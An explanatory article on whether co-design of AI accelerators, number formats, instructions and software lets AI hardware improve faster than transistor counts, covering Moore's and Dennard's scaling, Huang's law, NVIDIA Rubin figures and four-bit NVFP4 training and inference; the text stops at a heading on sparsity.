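# Can co-designed chips, firmware and compilers improve AI hardware faster than transistor counts grow?

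## Transistor counts, system performance and the layers between them

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, most of which is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Like other digital chips, they are made of transistors, microscopic switches that manufacturers pattern onto silicon by the billion. The number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. For decades, many people treated this trend as roughly the same as progress in computing.

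For about a decade, the speed at which accelerators run AI models has grown faster than their transistor counts. Chip companies credit the extra gain to co-design, the practice of designing chips, memory, links, software and AI models to fit one another. The size of this gain and how long it can last matter for forecasts of AI progress, which depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper and more plentiful. The baseline for measuring the gain is more complicated than popular accounts make it, because Moore's law describes transistor counts rather than speed.

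### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that at any given time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect spoils the whole chip. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that it had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

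Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke this growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Sixteen annual doublings since the first planar transistor of 1959 amount to an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness", meaning better devices and circuits that wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Design had contributed more than either bigger chips or smaller features. Moore expected this kind of design gain to run out after at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s, the rate now usually quoted.

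Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law still includes the cost condition, describing a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If costs rise more than that, the law, strictly read, fails even when transistor counts keep to the trend, and something like this has begun to happen.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, shrinking transistors also made them faster, for a separate reason that Robert Dennard of IBM worked out in 1974. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) summarizes it. Suppose manufacturers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower the voltages by the same factor. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared by κ², so the energy falls by κ³. Each transistor switches κ times faster, and κ² times as many fit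 into the same area, so the number of switching events per second in that area rises by κ³. This cancels the saving in energy, and power per unit area stays constant. With κ at 1.4, a typical step, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, runs them 1.4 times as fast and uses no more power.

The scheme depends on lowering voltages, which cannot fall indefinitely. A transistor counts as "off" when its gate voltage is below a threshold, but some current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate of growth depends on the thermal voltage, which varies with temperature but not with transistor size. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) equates a tenfold spread in leakage with a threshold difference of about 100 millivolts at operating temperature, on chips that then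 ran at 1 to 1.2 volts.

Horowitz and colleagues date the stall in supply voltage to the 130 nm process node. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its label once roughly matched a physical dimension but no longer does. Dennard and colleagues calculated that, at 90 nm, lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance. If voltage stays constant while dimensions keep shrinking and clock speeds keep rising, power density doubles with every generation, and so does the heat that must be removed from each square millimetre.

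Processor clock speeds levelled off around 2005, while transistor counts kept climbing, because voltage had stopped falling and designers had no room left to absorb further increases in power density. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density in microprocessors had already risen about 30-fold since the mid-1980s, mainly because designers raised clock frequencies much faster than the transistors alone allowed.

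The same 2005 paper listed three ways to reduce power. Two units running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed while using less energy, provided that the work divides into parallel parts. Specialised hardware avoids the overhead of a general-purpose processor. Reformulating the problem to need less computation can cut power by orders of magnitude, more than any other method in the paper. Matrix multiplication is very parallel and repetitive, and AI models tolerate a good deal of reformulation, so accelerators could use all three methods more fully than ordinary processors could.

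### The baseline in 2026

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which entered general availability in July 2026, has 336 billion transistors. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, puts the increase over its predecessor, Blackwell, at 62%, which implies about 208 billion for Blackwell. The two chips came out about two years apart, so at that pace transistor counts double in a little under three years. The most prominent accelerator line is therefore now growing more slowly than the textbook rate of doubling every two years.

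Rubin's transistors sit on two dies (pieces of silicon) made on N3P, a 3 nm node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each die measures around 800 mm², according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). That gives roughly 210 million transistors per square millimetre. A single die cannot grow much larger because a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a mask, the reticle, and can expose only a limited field at a time. At that limit, a designer can get more transistors from a denser node or from more dies.

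Density still improves with each node, but the benefits that used to accompany it have thinned out. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives estimates for one transistor's worth of circuitry, with the 12 nm node set to 1:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
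| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

*Defying Moore* estimates that from 5 nm to 3 nm, transistor area falls by more than a third, but cost per transistor falls by only 4% and power does not fall at all. Between 12 nm and 3 nm, area shrinks about sevenfold while power falls only to 0.43 of its 12 nm level, so a square millimetre of 3 nm circuitry draws about three times as much power as one at 12 nm. Under Dennard's rules it would have drawn the same. The paper's cost figures are not fully consistent, since multiplying wafer price by area puts a 3 nm transistor at 0.37 of the 12 nm cost, while the table gives 0.50. Both calculations show cost savings getting smaller down to 5 nm, but only the table's cost row shows them nearly stopping from 5 nm to 3 nm.

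Reports disagree on the price of a 2 nm wafer. Design & Reuse, a trade site, puts it at $30,000 or more, compared with about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, whereas PhoneArena relays a later report of $22,000 to $24,000. Cost per transistor falls only if density rises by a larger factor than wafer price, so at $30,000 a 2 nm wafer would need more than 1.5 times the density of a 3 nm wafer. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, mentions an analysis in which cost per transistor has not fallen for over a decade. The table above shows it halving after 12 nm, though the two roughly agree on the latest step.

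The other way to raise the count is to put several dies in one package. NVIDIA joins Rubin's two dies with a fast link so that software sees a single GPU, and has announced a Rubin Ultra with four. Its Rubin HPC, due in 2028, will have more than 50,000 processing cores against Rubin's 28,672, a sign of more dies per package according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026). Moore allowed for this in 1965, when he suggested that large systems might be cheaper to build from separately packaged smaller parts. Going from two dies to four doubles the transistor count, but unlike shrinking transistors, it also doubles the silicon to pay for and roughly doubles the heat to remove. Performance per package therefore rises, though performance per dollar or per watt may not.

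Headline counts can also include more than processors. PC Gamer pointed out that NVIDIA's figure of six trillion transistors for a Vera Rubin "superchip" could not come from its GPU dies. The board's two Rubin GPUs and one Vera central processor have about 0.9 trillion transistors in total, using Wccftech's figure of 227 billion for the Vera. Memory probably supplies most of the rest. A memory chip of this type uses one transistor for each bit, and the 288 gigabytes attached to each Rubin come to 2.3 trillion bits, or 4.6 trillion for the pair. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reports 220 trillion transistors per rack. By the same calculation, the rack's 72 GPUs account for about 24 trillion of these and their memory for about 166 trillion. The relevant count for arithmetic performance is that of the compute dies, 336 billion per Rubin.

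### From process node to serving software

Several layers of engineering lie between a transistor and an answer on a user's screen. The process node determines how many transistors fit on a die, how fast they switch and how much energy each switch uses. Chip architects then divide the transistors among matrix units, on-chip memory and control circuitry. They also choose which number formats the matrix units accept (32, 16, 8 or 4 bits per number) and how much work a single instruction sets off. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the compute dies in the same package. Links between packages then join dozens of accelerators into a rack-scale system that works as one machine (72 accelerators in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72).

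The lowest software layer is firmware, which runs on the device and controls its clocks, power, scheduling and links. A compiler turns the description of a model into kernels, the individual programs that run on the accelerator, such as one matrix multiplication. Serving software batches requests from many users and schedules the two phases of running a language model. In prefill, the model processes the input, and in decode, it produces output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is also a layer, because its developers decide how much arithmetic each token takes. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parameter blocks for any one token.

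*Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) names "extreme co-design" as the foundation of the company's current products and extends the idea to power delivery and cooling. *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the platform's seven chips as one system, and the unit NVIDIA sells has grown from the GPU to the rack and then to groups of 40 racks. Much of this is marketing language, but a detail in NVIDIA's July 2026 post on the Rubin GPU architecture better shows what the term means in practice.

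Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, and engineers call the number of products in each sum K. When software splits a large model across many GPUs, each GPU often computes a smaller part of the output matrix, but K stays the same. NVIDIA therefore doubled the amount of data that Rubin's matrix units handle along K in each clock cycle, so a multiplication that took four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. Designers considering only a single GPU would have had less reason to make this change. Once the matrix units were faster, softmax became another bottleneck. This step in language models turns scores into proportions and requires many exponentials, so NVIDIA quadrupled the rate at which each core computes 16-bit exponentials relative to the original Blackwell.

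Co-design is different from vertical integration, in which one company controls several layers of the stack, though NVIDIA practises both. It designs the GPU, the central processor, the links and the compiler, and TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* reported that it was changing its compilers and runtime software in step with the new chip. NVIDIA also co-designs with other companies. TSMC makes the dies, and NVIDIA credits part of Rubin's 2.8-fold rise in memory bandwidth to joint engineering with the memory industry. A company could also own every layer and let its teams work separately, so whether ownership makes co-design easier is an empirical question.

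### Why the gains multiply

A simple identity keeps track of where a gain comes from:

useful work per second = transistors × peak operations per second per transistor × utilisation ÷ operations needed per unit of work

If the unit of work is one token, a system's output in tokens per second is, by definition, its transistor count times its peak throughput per transistor times its utilisation, divided by the operations needed per token. Peak throughput is the number of operations per second a chip could do if it never had to wait, and utilisation is the share of that peak a real workload reaches. Because these factors multiply, so do improvements at different layers. For example, a hypothetical new generation might have 1.6 times the transistors, 3 times the peak throughput per transistor and 1.2 times the utilisation, and run a model that needs half as many operations per token. Its output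 would be 1.6 × 3 × 1.2 × 2, or about 11.5, times higher. Dividing by the growth in transistors gives a gain of about 7 times per transistor.

Rubin's peak is 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations per second, in NVIDIA's four-bit format NVFP4, and SiliconANGLE gives 10 for Blackwell. Rubin has 1.62 times as many transistors, so the fivefold rise means about 3.1 times the peak throughput per transistor. The stated peak also depends on the workload the manufacturer has in mind. For training, Tom's Hardware lists 35 petaflops for Rubin in the same format, 3.5 times Blackwell, which cuts the gain in peak throughput per transistor to about 2.2 times.

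Utilisation is where the promise of a new node tends to leak away. *Defying Moore* models what happens to an accelerator of fixed design when its makers move it from 12 nm to 3 nm at the same die size of about 800 mm². The compute area holds 6.7 times as much circuitry and the clock runs 2.165 times as fast, so peak throughput rises 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth stays the same, on the reasoning that memory improves independently of the node on which the processor is made. The model then sorts a workload's running time into shares that depend on computation, on memory bandwidth and on latency (waiting for individual pieces of data), and speeds up each share separately:

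speedup = 1 ÷ (bandwidth share ÷ 1 + compute share ÷ 14.5 + latency share ÷ latency speedup)

For a language model, 26% of the time goes on waiting for memory, 64% is limited by peak throughput and 10% is latency-bound. If latency-bound work speeds up with the square root of the extra circuitry, about 2.6 times, the run time falls to 0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039 of the original, a speedup of 2.9. About three-quarters of the remaining time goes on waiting for memory. Peak throughput has risen 14.5-fold, but utilisation has fallen to a fifth of what it was. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm yields a speedup of only 1.45.

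The article checks its model against measurements on two older NVIDIA chips, the V100 and its successor, the A100. The predicted gain matched or exceeded the measured gain in all six applications. For a language model, the prediction was 2.3 and the measurement 2.1, while for a recommendation system they were 1.8 and 1.2. The 2.9 figure is therefore more likely too high than too low. It assumes that designers leave the architecture unchanged, which they never do, so it measures only what the node contributes.

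The factors in the identity are not independent. As the example shows, adding peak throughput that memory cannot supply with data lowers utilisation. An "operation" must also mean the same thing on both sides of a comparison. A four-bit multiplication needs far fewer transistors than a 32-bit one, so switching to the smaller format raises peak throughput per transistor, but this is a real gain only if the model still gives equally good answers. Skipping multiplications by zero can be counted as more operations per second or as fewer operations per token, but counting it as both would double-count the gain. The formula also omits power, which has limited how many transistors can switch at once, and how fast, since the end of Dennard scaling.

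### Huang's law

The claim that accelerators outpace Moore's law is known as Huang's law, though it is loosely defined. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, traced its history in 2025. At an NVIDIA conference in 2018, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, against tenfold under Moore's law, and that "there's a new law going on". IEEE Spectrum soon called it Huang's law. In 2020 Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal defined it as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years. The same article quoted a faster rate from NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, of a 317-fold gain on an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020, or more than a doubling every year.

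Over ten years, the slower version of Huang's law, a doubling every two years, gives a gain of 2⁵, or 32-fold. The faster version, a doubling every year, gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024-fold. If transistor counts also double every two years, the gain per transistor left to attribute to co-design is barely more than 1-fold under the slower version and 32-fold under the faster one. Huang's own comparison overstated Moore's law, since tenfold in five years means a doubling every 18 months, and the usual two-year rate gives less than sixfold.

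The published figures, converted to a common ten-year basis, spread out as follows. The last column divides by the 32-fold growth of Moore's law.

| Claim | Growth per year | Over ten years | Gain beyond Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 16-bit operations, 2008–2025 | 1.32× | 16× | 0.5× |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41× | 32× | 1× |
| NVIDIA, 1,000-fold in 11 years to 2023 | 1.87× | about 530× | 17× |
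| Huang's 2018 speech, 25-fold in five years | 1.90× | 625× | 20× |
| Doubling every year | 2.00× | 1,024× | 32× |
| Dally in 2020, 317-fold in 7.5 years | 2.16× | about 2,160× | 68× |

The smallest gain, in the top row, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and is cited in The Chip Letter. It holds the number format fixed at 16 bits, and by that measure accelerators have improved more slowly than Moore's law. NVIDIA's figures include gains from smaller formats, new instructions and other design changes. NVIDIA attributes only about 2.5-fold of its 1,000-fold gain to better process nodes. Much of the disagreement over Huang's law is about which factors of the identity should count. NVIDIA also chose the calculations and starting dates behind its rows, and the rows do not all measure the same thing. Huang's 2018 figure was for molecular simulation, which is not an AI workload.

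Dividing by 32 assumes that transistor counts doubled every two years, the textbook rate. If they instead grew 62% per generation, as they did from Blackwell to Rubin, five generations in ten years would multiply the count by only about 11. Performance that doubled every year would then require about a 92-fold gain per transistor. One generation is weak evidence for a ten-year trend, but it does show that co-design must contribute more when transistor growth slows.

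The journalist Joel Hruska rejected Huang's law in a 2020 ExtremeTech article, which The Chip Letter answers point by point. Hruska argued that the law cannot exist independently of Moore's law, that eight years of data were too few, and that manufacturers had been making easy improvements that would run out. The first point is right in that transistor count is one of the factors that multiply to give system performance, but it does not address the size of the others. The second is less persuasive now that more years have passed, although Hruska's proposed test, whether the trend still holds in 2030, remains open. The Chip Letter largely concedes the third and offers a weaker law, under which accelerators will improve faster than Moore's law but at a rate that declines over time. Almost any plausible future would satisfy that, so it is a useful forecast only with figures for the present gain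 per transistor and how fast that gain is shrinking.

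## Number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity

An accelerator's peak throughput per transistor rises when each multiplication takes less silicon and less energy. Designers have achieved this with shorter numbers, instructions that each do more work, and sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. NVIDIA counts a roughly 1,000-fold gain for a single chip over a decade. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, credited about 16-fold of that gain to number formats, 12.5-fold to instructions and 2-fold to sparsity. Programmers have to adapt models and kernels to each method, and the speedup users get depends on how well they do it.

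### What a multiplication costs

Dally's slides list the energy and silicon area of basic operations on a 45 nm process. Newer processes have lowered all of these figures, but the ratios between operations explain most of what follows.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
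| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 | – |

A 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 18.5 times as much energy and 27 times as much area as an 8-bit integer multiplication, although the numbers are only four times as long. Binary multiplication, like long multiplication, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-bit numbers produce n² single-digit products. Cutting 32 bits to 8 reduces these from 1,024 to 64, a factor of 16. In the table, the same cut reduces the energy of integer multiplication 15.5-fold and its area 12-fold. Addition handles each digit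 once, so its energy and area fall only in proportion to length.

In a floating-point number, some bits hold the digits (the significand) and others hold an exponent that places the point. To multiply two numbers, the circuit multiplies the significands but only adds the exponents. FP32 has a 24-bit significand and FP16 an 11-bit one, and the square of 24/11 is 4.8, close to the 4.7-fold difference in multiplier area. Exponent bits therefore add little area, so the short formats for AI keep a wide range of values and give up precision. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has the same range as FP32 with far fewer digits.

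Shorter number formats reduce the energy of multiplying numbers more than the energy of moving them. Fetching 32 bits from DRAM takes about 170 times the energy of a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. Halving the length of the numbers halves the data moved, but cuts the energy and chip area needed for multiplication to about a quarter. If designers fill the freed area with more multipliers, the chip needs twice the memory bandwidth to keep them busy.

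NVIDIA lists 4 petaflops at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits for matrix arithmetic on one Rubin GPU. Going from 8 to 4 bits doubles the rate instead of quadrupling it, probably in part because the matrix units add up the products in higher precision regardless of the input format. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) note in *Vera Rubin*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that NVIDIA widened the matrix units only for 8-bit and 4-bit inputs. Throughput at 16 bits rose 1.6-fold over Blackwell, about as much as the transistor count, so a model that runs in 16 bits gets about the same peak throughput per transistor as before.

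### Four-bit formats with shared scale factors

Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so the spacing between those values matters. Dally compared the worst rounding error of several four-bit formats. It was 33% for integers, because 1.5 has to round to 1 or 2. It was 13% for a floating-point format and 9% for a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. Logarithmic numbers can be multiplied by adding their logarithms, but they are hard to sum. The four-bit formats in NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin chips are floating-point.

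A 4-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one significand bit, which gives the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The numbers in a model span a far wider range, so software divides them into small blocks and stores each block with a scale factor that multiplies all its values. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit floating-point scale, and one 32-bit scale covers the whole matrix. In MXFP4, an open industry format, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. Including the block scales, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 takes 4.25.

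Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.3. The ideal scale is 0.3 ÷ 6, or 0.05. Dividing by that scale turns 0.3 into 6, which converts back exactly. The value 0.11 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.10, and 0.01 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. In MXFP4, the next available scale above 0.05 is 0.0625, which turns 0.3 into 4.8. That rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.25, a loss of one sixth. NVFP4 also rounds its scale, but by at most about 6%.

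Blackwell's matrix units apply the scale factors as they add up the products of each block, so a kernel needs no separate step to convert the numbers back. The extra circuitry uses little energy. According to Dally, support for the scales added 0.8% to energy use on an experimental 5 nm chip that NVIDIA's researchers built for four-bit arithmetic with a scale for each short vector.

### Accuracy in training

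Rounding does more harm in training than in use, because the errors feed into every later update of the model. Training a layer involves three matrix multiplications: one computes the layer's output, one passes the error signal (the gradient) back to the previous layer, and one computes the changes to the weights.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in four-bit NVFP4 and once in eight-bit FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and finished slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it scored 56.7 against 59.5. NVIDIA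 suspected noise in the coding tests because one of the two scores dropped at the last checkpoint.

These results depended on several techniques. Training diverged when NVIDIA used four bits in every layer, so about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in 16 bits. Attention, the embedding layers and the master copy of the weights also stay in higher precision. A random rotation (a Hadamard transform) spreads any outlier over its neighbours before the weight-update multiplication, so that one large number does not push the rest of its block to zero. Each block of weights has the same scale in the forward and backward passes. Gradients are rounded up or down at random, with probabilities set by distance, so that the errors average out. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise. Removing any one of these techniques made the 12-billion-parameter model converge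 worse.

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for its own Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable training over 25 trillion tokens. The number of gradient entries that were exactly zero grew during training, and a comparison of smaller twin models showed about three times as many in NVFP4 as in BF16. Where the NVFP4 twin had zeros, the BF16 twin had many entries smaller than a trillionth. Four-bit rounding had turned these into zeros, so the loss of information was probably slight. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper on the family, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes the largest model, both report small gaps in training loss.

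The most systematic comparison is *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), by a team from NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat. The team trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on up to 1 trillion tokens each, adding published techniques to NVIDIA's 2025 recipe one at a time. The combined recipe cut the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points on the dense model and 0.36 on the mixture-of-experts model, well beyond the variation between repeated runs. The largest single gain came from replacing random rounding of gradients with another unbiased method that makes smaller errors, and choosing better scales for the other numbers in the backward pass.

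| Model | Baseline | Loss gap to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens (2025) | FP8 | under 1%, ending just above 1.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, dense (Agrusa and colleagues) | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion active parameters (Agrusa and colleagues) | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Mixture of experts, 8 billion active parameters (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*) | BF16 | under 0.6% |
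| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | BF16, over segments of the run | under 0.4% on average |

The gap seems to shrink as models grow, though the rows differ in recipe and length of training. Some layers still need high precision. With all layers in four bits, even the improved recipe of Agrusa and colleagues diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens, although a close variant had worked on small models and short runs. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A short test can therefore rule out a recipe that fails at once, but it cannot show that a recipe is safe for a long run, where four-bit arithmetic would save the most money.

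A 1% gap in loss barely changes test scores, but closing it can take much more training. In the 2025 paper, NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both four-bit formats. The final loss was about 2.5% worse than BF16's with MXFP4 and about 1.5% worse with NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4. At the same rate, closing a remaining gap of 0.4% to 1.2% would take roughly 15% to 40% more training. The rate surely varies with model size, but the extra training would offset some of the gain from NVFP4's peak speed, which is four times that of BF16 on the original Blackwell and six times on Blackwell Ultra, its 2025 successor.

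Training also speeds up by less than the peak rate suggests because parts of it do not use four-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs completed a training test from the MLPerf benchmark suite in 64.6 minutes with NVFP4. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 Blackwell GPUs with FP8, although the peak rate for NVFP4 on Blackwell Ultra is three times that for FP8. The result is consistent with about 70% of the running time speeding up threefold and the rest not at all.

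### Accuracy and software in inference

Running a trained model tolerates low precision better than training does, because rounding errors no longer feed into the weights. Developers usually convert the model after training and choose which parts can use four bits. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA put the experts of a mixture-of-experts model into NVFP4, left several other components in FP8 and kept the rest in BF16. The model shrank from 61.5 to 20.9 gigabytes, a factor of 2.9 instead of the ideal 3.6. Across 25 benchmarks in text, images, video and audio, the median loss of accuracy was under 1%, the same as for a version in FP8. A median can hide a bad result on one task, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also reports little loss. A BF16 model and its compressed versions, at 4.8 to 4.9 bits per number, all scored between 25.5 and 26.3 on the same benchmark.

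MLPerf sets a minimum accuracy but does not measure how much accuracy is lost to lower precision. According to NVIDIA, the minimum for the language model DeepSeek-R1 is 99% of the 16-bit version's accuracy. NVIDIA's NVFP4 submissions have met the suite's requirements. These tests provide little evidence about rare failures, or about long tasks in which an early mistake affects everything after it.

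NVFP4 needs kernels that match the chip. *SM120 (RTX PRO 6000) NVFP4 MoE Performance Report* describes a user's attempts to run a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in NVFP4 on workstation versions of Blackwell, using the serving program vLLM. Several software paths produced garbage at 5 to 7 tokens per second, another returned invalid numbers, and a working configuration reached about 50 tokens per second. Many systems speed up decode with a small draft module that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. The Qwen model's draft module had learned from four-bit values, but the working configuration used fallback kernels with 16-bit values, which differ slightly. The user blamed this mismatch for a rise in wrong guesses, and switching the module on cut throughput by 22%. When NVIDIA converted most of Nemotron 3.5 Super's draft module to four bits alongside the rest of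 the model, the number of tokens accepted per check fell only from 4.61 to 4.59.

Even with working kernels, faster matrix units can spend much of their time idle. Attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another, uses one matrix multiplication to produce scores, applies a softmax to them, and then uses a second matrix multiplication to apply the result. In November 2026, about two years after Blackwell introduced NVFP4, NVIDIA (2026) published a new attention kernel for the workstation chip. Previously, the chip's matrix units sat idle while the softmax processed a tile of scores, because the scores still filled the registers (the small stores that feed the arithmetic circuits). The new kernel splits each tile in half and reuses a half's registers as soon as it has packed the softmax results into four bits, so the next multiplication can start earlier. It ran up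 to 1.64 times as fast as the old kernel. At Reactor, a company that serves video and world models, total latency fell by up to 15%.

Rubin changes the formats again. Its matrix units accept a block scale with one more exponent bit, which covers a wider range, and they have an eighth more of the dedicated memory where results accumulate. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that kernels can keep scale factors in that memory, separate from the results, instead of carefully interleaving the two. The chip can also read weights as 3-bit codes. Each code points to one of eight 8-bit values in a table shared by 512 neighbouring weights, and the matrix unit looks up the value during the multiplication. Including the table, each weight takes 3.125 bits.

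Storing each weight as one of eight table values saves memory but not arithmetic, because the multiplication runs in FP8, at half the four-bit rate. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights alone would fill about four Rubin packages, compared with six in NVFP4. Decode would speed up wherever reading the weights limits it. The table values can be placed wherever the weights cluster, which four-bit floating point does not allow. However, one table has to serve 512 weights, whereas NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16. Whether accuracy holds up will depend on how well software fits the tables.

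### Larger instructions

A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers to work on before it does any arithmetic. On an ordinary central processor, this overhead far exceeds the energy used for the arithmetic. In Dally's 28 nm example, an instruction uses 250 picojoules, of which the 16-bit addition accounts for 0.032. GPU instructions have less overhead, about 30 picojoules on the 45 nm figures. Dally uses the same figure whether the instruction performs one multiply-add (a multiplication whose result is added to a running sum) or a whole block of a matrix multiplication.

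| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to the arithmetic | Share of all energy spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2,000% | 5% |
| Four 16-bit multiply-adds | 6 | 500% | 17% |
| Block of a 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 27% | 79% |
| Block of an 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 19% | 84% |

Dally's slide lists overheads of 22% and 16% for the matrix instructions. Those figures match the overhead as a share of total energy, while the 2,000% and 500% above them are relative to the energy of the arithmetic alone. The table here uses one definition of overhead for every row.

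Shorter number formats and larger instructions save the most energy when used together. An 8-bit multiply-add uses about 0.3 picojoules, a fifth of what a 16-bit one uses. If each were issued as its own instruction, however, it would still carry 30 picojoules of overhead, and the total would fall by only 4%, from 31.5 to 30.3 picojoules. In a matrix block, the arithmetic for roughly 500 of these operations takes 160 picojoules, and each operation uses about 0.36 picojoules including its share of the overhead. Moving from single 16-bit instructions to the 8-bit block therefore cuts the energy per multiply-add almost 90-fold, with a factor of about 5 from the format and 18 from spreading the overhead. Overhead is then only about a sixth of the total, so larger blocks can save little more energy by spreading it further.

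Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold rise in dense four-bit throughput over Blackwell to 1.4 times as many cores, a clock 1.25 times as fast and matrix units twice as wide. The units are wider along K, the number of products in each sum, and each core now performs 32,768 four-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle.

A wide instruction wastes capacity when the matrix does not fill it. Blackwell Ultra reached its higher four-bit rate with instructions that take 96 products along K, a width Ibarra and colleagues call awkward. For example, a layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra has a dimension of 8,192, which fills exactly 64 passes of a 128-wide instruction but leaves the last pass of a 96-wide one a third full. Rubin keeps the 96-wide instruction and adds a 128-wide one. Neither speeds up operations other than matrix multiplication, such as softmax.

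Programmers must also write code for specific instructions. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) describes serving DeepSeek models on Blackwell with kernels built around the chip's new matrix and memory-access instructions. Kernels for Hopper, the previous generation, do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them from scratch. Ibarra and colleagues report that Blackwell kernels run on Rubin but need retuning to reach full speed, and they expect Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, to require another large rewrite.

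### Sparsity in fixed patterns

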